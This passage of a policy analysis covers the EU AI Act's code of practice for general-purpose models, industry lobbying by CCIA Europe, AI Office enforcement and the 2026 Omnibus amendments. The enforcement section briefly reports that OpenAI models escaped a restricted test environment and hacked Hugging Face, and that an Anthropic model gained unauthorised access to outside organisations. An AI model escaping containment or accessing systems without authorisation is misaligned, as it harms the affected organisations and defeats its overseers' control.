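The first exception applies to each risk separately. If a new flagship model is much better at finding software flaws but no better at anything relevant to biological weapons, outsiders have to test it for the first risk but may not have to test it for the second. This is easier on companies than the third draft, which would have required outside testing for both.

After releasing a model, signatories must also give enough evaluators free access to its most capable version and to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe.

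De Champris's phrase "overly prescriptive" fairly describes a commitment that goes well beyond the Act's brief mention of internal or independent external testing. Whether the commitment is disproportionate depends on how much a company's own tests miss, and he gave no evidence about that.

### Are signatories worse off?

"Without meaningful improvements, signatories remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories," de Champris said. The European Commission, by contrast, promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers would have if they proved compliance another way.

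The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company that doesn't sign the Code must still prove its compliance by other means. The July guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

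Signatories also get a say in how the AI Office interprets the Code, through a Signatory Taskforce that the Office chairs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting where they discussed clauses that let a company relax its own safety standards if a competitor releases an unsafe model. The AI Office told them that a company could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

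De Champris's claim still has some merit. A non-signatory has not promised to hire outside evaluators or answer copyright complaints, and can argue that the Act requires neither, while a signatory has given the regulator a detailed list to check it against. Non-signatories probably did have the advantage during the first year, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking these rules and signatories took on work that their rivals could postpone.

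That advantage depended on the AI Office accepting less from non-signatories once it had enforcement powers, which does not seem to have happened. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from the questions the AI Office sent in August 2026 that it expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this is an informed reading. If it is right, the Code has become the standard for all providers. That weakens the claim that signatories are worse off, but it supports the industry's older worry that a voluntary code would become mandatory in practice.

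### The lawmakers' complaint

Several of the Parliament's AI specialists thought the companies had got too much. Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak objected to last-minute changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. In a letter that Voss posted on LinkedIn, quoted by Andrews, they asked how the Commission could safeguard due process when it had not consulted the Parliament on the changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

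The word "reportedly" is important because the lawmakers were repeating an allegation that Nemitz and Oueslati had made in June. The text partly supports them on transparency. The public can read only summaries, from which the company has removed what it considers commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check much. But the AI Office sees the full reports, so the change weakened outside scrutiny more than official supervision.

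Benifei was also more positive than the letter suggests. He said that the Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code". De Champris described the late changes to the safety chapter as streamlining, while Benifei described the same changes as a concession. They also disagreed about who had won on copyright.

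### Who signed

In December 2024 de Champris warned that developers' adherence to the Code was "seriously at risk". A day after the final Code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had still not committed to it.

Most of them then signed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first group on 1 August, and Anthropic also signed. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. Some small companies had dropped off the list and others had joined, but all of those large developers remained on it.

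Google signed the Code with reservations. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports Google's warning that the EU's rules could have unintended consequences. In its announcement, Google mentioned departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets, so it shared de Champris's objections.

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. De Champris had made almost exactly the same argument the week before. Apple, another CCIA member, is not on the list of signatories either, though that alone does not show that it refused. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

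Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". This fits de Champris's view that copyright was the worst part of the final text, but his example of excess was external evaluations, which are in the chapter xAI signed.

The December warning was mostly wrong as a forecast, but it concerned a draft that the drafters later changed, partly in the companies' favour. A threat not to sign can help bring about the changes that make signing acceptable. The signatures also do not prove that the companies considered the Code proportionate. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and a company may well sign a text it dislikes to avoid a worse relationship with its regulator. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft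 and OpenAI, among others, evidently did not think that signing would leave them worse off overall.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

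Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about protection against theft, monitoring after release, and how much access outside evaluators get. It sent some developers no request because it had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

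Two security incidents made the exercise more urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

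Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened at OpenAI. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, an exemption Microsoft sought in the 2023 negotiations. But the Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and a company that releases a model must have managed the risks that arose during its development. Neither argument is much help if the model involved is never put on the market.

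Both companies had signed the safety chapter, but this did not protect them from formal questions, although the incidents would probably have led to questions for any company. The incidents also make it harder to dismiss the chapter's subject as speculative, since loss of control and cyberattacks are two of the four risks it names. They do not show that outside evaluators would have caught the problem.

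Many critics think that enforcement is too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Voss as saying it was "not on the level" he would like, and cites a New York Times finding that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups asked the EU to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

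The Commission is preparing for longer cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation would see the case file only through outside advisers.

### What compliance costs

Whether the Code's burden is disproportionate depends on what it is compared with, and de Champris's statement includes no figure for the cost of following the Code. Nobody else seems to have published a measured cost either. The commonly quoted estimates are forecasts for other parts of the Act.

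The Commission paid for the best-known estimate, a 2021 study by the consultancies ICF and Wavestone and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Based on that study, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies objected that this misused its figures, partly by counting the full price of quality management systems that many companies already have. The trade association DigitalEurope produced its own figure for start-ups in 2023.

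None of these numbers covers outside evaluators, safety reports or a copyright complaints channel. The 2021 figures also predate the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The signatories have worked under the Code for more than a year and could supply better figures. The large developers among them have a clear interest in publishing any that support the case for lighter rules.

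## From the call to pause the AI Act to the 2026 amendments

On 26 June 2025, two weeks before the final Code was published, the EU's heads of state and government met in Brussels. CCIA Europe asked them to "stop the clock" by delaying the dates when further parts of the AI Act would begin to apply. De Champris said the Commission should be told to "pause and simplify", so that companies had "a fair shot to comply and compete". Friedlaender said Europe could not lead on AI "with one foot on the brake".

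Poland had already suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Agence Europe reported that the idea was gaining ground in Germany too. A week after CCIA Europe's appeal, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Airbus and Mistral signed it, so the demand was not only American.

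### The case for a pause

CCIA Europe argued that companies cannot comply with rules whose details do not exist yet. This argument is strongest for high-risk systems, because the Act sets out their requirements in general terms and European standards bodies then write the technical standards that make them concrete. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software must make it appropriately accurate. Without a standard, the company has to guess which tests and error rates a regulator will accept, and may have to redo the work later. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and the standards were late. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had herself said in early June that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready.

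The argument was weaker for general-purpose models. The missing Code and guidelines were published in July, shortly before the duties began, and a provider that misread them had a year to correct the mistake before the Commission could impose fines.

CCIA Europe wanted the pause to last "as long as necessary standards remain unavailable or delayed" and proposed no end date. According to SOMO, industry representatives often dominate the bodies that write such standards. An open-ended pause would have given companies little reason to speed up that work, though this doesn't mean they slowed it on purpose.

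### The €3.4 trillion figure

De Champris also argued that the EU had to act if it was serious about its "€3.4 trillion AI promise". CCIA Europe described this number as the Commission's projection of what AI would add to the EU economy by 2030. In a consultation response the same month, CCIA Europe (2025) called it the expected "net impact" of AI.

The figure appears to come from research for Amazon, a CCIA member, and it covers more than AI. In 2022 the consultancy Public First estimated for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, that Europe could gain €2.8 trillion by meeting the EU's "Digital Decade" goals for digital skills, infrastructure, public services and the use of technology by businesses. The estimate is in gross value added, the value of the goods and services an economy produces, according to Irish Tech News' *Digital Transformation can grow EU economy by 2.8 trillion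 euros*. Strand Partners' *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential in the Digital Decade* (2024), also produced for Amazon Web Services, added €600 billion for faster adoption of AI, bringing the total to €3.4 trillion.

Amazon itself described the total as the impact of "tech adoption". The part that Strand Partners added for AI is less than a fifth of it, although the older €2.8 trillion also includes some AI, because business use of AI is one of the Digital Decade targets. Like CCIA Europe, the World Economic Forum blurred this distinction, in a video that attributes the whole sum to AI adoption and gives it in dollars.

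The €600 billion also depends on Strand Partners' assumption that the share of European businesses using AI would keep growing by 32% a year, as it did in Amazon's surveys when it rose from 25% in 2022 to 33% in 2023. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) puts the share at only 13.5% for 2024. The two surveys may define AI use differently, but the gap is large enough to make the forecast look optimistic.

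More importantly for de Champris's argument, neither consultancy's total is an estimate of what the AI Act costs or what a pause would save. Amazon does report that 21% of businesses saw compliance and legal uncertainty as a significant barrier to adopting digital technology, and that these businesses planned to invest 48% less over three years than others. This gives him some support, although cautious companies may both worry more about regulation and invest less. But Strand Partners found that the biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills, which a pause in the AI Act would not have helped with.

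### The Commission's refusal

On 4 July 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". He explained that the deadlines were legal obligations. This was a good answer for the rules due in August, because the dates are part of the Act and neither the heads of government nor the Commission could suspend them alone. The Commission would have had to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council would have had to adopt it, in the five weeks between CCIA Europe's appeal and the August deadline. The amendments that eventually postponed other parts of the Act took about eight months.

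Opponents of a pause gave different reasons. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that the Commission's "misguided obsession with competitiveness and deregulation" was putting fundamental rights at risk. The lawmaker Michael McNamara said at an IAPP event that he could accept a delay, but that a long one might deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025, and the later amendments did not postpone them.

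### The AI Omnibus

By November the Commission had accepted much of the case for delaying the high-risk rules. On 19 November 2025 it proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, as part of a larger package on digital law. Late standards were one reason for the delay. Another was that many member states had missed their deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products.

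The Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the latest date would be 2 August 2028. If the Commission decided earlier that the standards were ready, the rules would apply six months after that decision for high-risk uses and twelve months after it for products.

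CCIA Europe's position on this mechanism changed. In its submission to the Commission's consultation before the proposal, it had asked for a delay until at least twelve months after the relevant standards and guidance became available. In January 2026, CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* called the Commission's version of this idea "complex and arbitrary" and asked for fixed dates instead. CCIA Europe said that six months was too short and that companies could not plan around a date that might move.

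That is a reasonable complaint, but fixed dates do not solve the problem CCIA Europe raised in June. If a standard comes out in October 2027, companies will have two months to apply it. The dates CCIA Europe wanted to fix were also the latest ones on offer.

The delay increases the number of AI systems that may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to meet them only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never substantially modifies it can therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but its earlier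 start date would have excluded systems launched during the sixteen months of the delay.

In March 2026, after two Parliament committees had settled their position, de Champris focused on a different deadline. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act would require providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and require those who publish deepfakes to label them. De Champris said in CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* that a twelve-month grace period was "crucial to show that the EU values innovation over red tape". The guidelines and the separate code of practice on marking were still unfinished, and CCIA Europe expected them only shortly before the rules took effect. The argument was the same as in June, but the facts supported it better here than they had for general-purpose models.

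The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments entered into force in July. The table compares CCIA Europe's main requests with the proposal and the final law.

| Subject | CCIA Europe's position | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
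|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The same dates at the latest, earlier if standards were ready | Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Twelve months' grace for new and existing systems, including for labelling duties | Grace until 2 February 2027 for marking by systems on the market before August 2026 | Grace until 2 December 2026 for marking by the same systems |
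| Registering systems that providers consider not high-risk | No request in the January 2026 paper, but criticism in May when the duty survived | End the duty | Duty remains |
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | Criticised the lack of an increase in November 2025, but made no request in the January 2026 paper | No change | No change from 10^25 operations |
| Relief for small companies | Extend it to companies of every size | Extend it to "small mid-caps" | Extended to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets |

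### "So few results"

De Champris criticised the deal in CCIA Europe's May statement, also titled *AI Omnibus*. He found it "disappointing to see so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results" and complained of a "glaring gap" between what politicians said about simplification and what they had done.

The 2026 amendments gave the tech industry several changes it had sought or welcomed. Postponement had been its main demand since June 2025, and the negotiators adopted the exact dates that CCIA Europe had asked for in January. CCIA Europe called the delay "the bare minimum", given how late the standards were. The final law also gives companies a clearer legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, a change CCIA Europe had called "fundamental". The AI Office now supervises most systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, a change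 CCIA Europe had welcomed because it spares companies such as Google from dealing with many national authorities.

He had a better case on simplification, since most of the high-risk duties will eventually apply much as before. The negotiators also rejected or weakened some of the Commission's own proposals. The Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market six months, until February 2027, to comply with the marking rules, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The final law gave them four months. CCIA Europe's claim that developers would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August" was therefore wrong for those systems, but fair for anyone launching a new one that month. CCIA Europe had also asked to delay the marking of AI-generated text until the technology worked, but the final law still covers text.

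CCIA Europe's main example of a missed opportunity was registration. A company whose system is used in a sensitive area can decide for itself that the system is not high-risk, for instance because it only tidies up job applications before a person reads them. In return, the company has to list the system in a public EU database. DOT Europe argued that a company with concrete reasons for its decision should not have to register. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, called the proposed change "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". The lawmakers had good reason to keep the requirement, since registration is a small burden compared with the high-risk duties the company avoids, and without it regulators and researchers might never learn that the company had exempted itself.

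### Is the compute threshold outdated?

On the day of the proposal, CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) criticised the Commission for not raising the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk. The statement quoted the office's deputy head, Alexandre Roure, rather than de Champris, and the sentence on the threshold had no named author.

A model's training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The factor is 6 because, for every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

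Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would fall below the threshold, at 6.3 × 10^24. If the EU raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it too.

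The best argument for raising the threshold is that the Act reserves its heaviest duties for the most advanced models, and a model from 2024 is no longer one of them. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold with models well behind the best. But developers also keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so a model trained with 10^25 operations today can do more than one trained with the same number in 2023. That is a reason to leave the threshold alone or even lower it. An increase is also hard to reconcile with Friedlaender's letter of October 2023, which said that smaller models could have as much impact as larger ones.

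The Commission can change the threshold without the Omnibus or any other new legislation. Article 51 lets it do so through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. CCIA Europe can still ask the Commission for a higher threshold.

### Company size and risk

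The original Act gave small and medium-sized companies some relief, such as simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines. The Omnibus extended several of these measures to small mid-caps, which have outgrown the usual definition of a small business. The German AI Association supported this because these companies still have the same difficulties with compliance and raising capital (KIBV, 2026).

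CCIA Europe wanted the relief to apply to companies of every size. It argued in January that an AI system's risk depends on what it is and how people use it, and that using company size "as a proxy for risk is deeply flawed and discriminatory". The claim about risk is largely right. A biased recruitment tool does the same harm to an applicant whether ten people built it or ten thousand. CCIA Europe could also fairly ask why a short form is good enough for a small company's high-risk system but not for a large company's.

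But the relief exists mainly because small companies find compliance harder to afford. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) cites a Commission analysis in which a small company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000. That is 16% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €2 million, and about 0.0003% for one with €100 billion.

The request's most striking effect would be on fines. For breaches of most high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. If the EU applied the small-company rule to everyone, as CCIA Europe's paper proposes, the maximum for a company with a turnover of €100 billion would fall from €3 billion to €15 million, which would hardly deter it.

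This is also hard to reconcile with the association's appeals on behalf of European businesses. De Champris's 2023 warning about "European champions" is a good reason to help start-ups, but it does little to justify giving Amazon or Google the same help, which would remove one of the few advantages that smaller rivals have under the Act. CCIA Europe has at least consistently opposed different rules for companies of different sizes, as Friedlaender did in 2023.

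### Did the Omnibus follow Big Tech's requests?

Consumer and digital rights groups thought the Commission had given the industry too much. Agustín Reyna of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", according to Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

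The most detailed version of this criticism is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). The two groups took the Commission's proposed changes to data protection law and the AI Act and set them beside what technology companies and their associations had asked for, mostly in consultation submissions and lobbying papers. They found three matches on the AI Act:

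- DigitalEurope and DOT Europe had asked for an end to the registration duty.
- CCIA, DigitalEurope and Meta had asked for a delay.
- Google and the Information Technology Industry Council had asked for wider permission to use sensitive data against bias.

The quotations show that the proposal gave large technology companies several things they wanted, but they are weaker evidence that the companies caused the changes, because others had asked for the same things. The European AI Forum, a network of European AI associations, said that AI companies in Europe had long demanded the delay and easier registration. Poland, the Czech Republic and Airbus had also wanted a pause, and the standards were late. SOMO has argued that some groups claiming to speak for small businesses, such as Allied for Startups, depend on money from large technology companies. Allied for Startups denies that its sponsors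 influence its positions. But such funding can't explain why the Polish and Czech governments supported a pause.

The method also tends to find influence because it starts from the changes the Commission made and looks for lobbyists who had requested them. It leaves out requests the Commission rejected, which on the AI Act included a higher compute threshold and the change to the copyright rules that CCIA Europe wanted. A fuller test would list everything the companies asked for and count how much they got. The two groups were more careful about one data protection change, on automated decisions, where they thought insurers had mattered more than technology companies.

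Their comparison dates from January 2026, so it covers only the Commission's proposal. Of the three AI Act changes they examined, the delay became law, and so did the wider use of sensitive data, with a "strict necessity" test and other safeguards. The Parliament and the Council rejected the change to registration.
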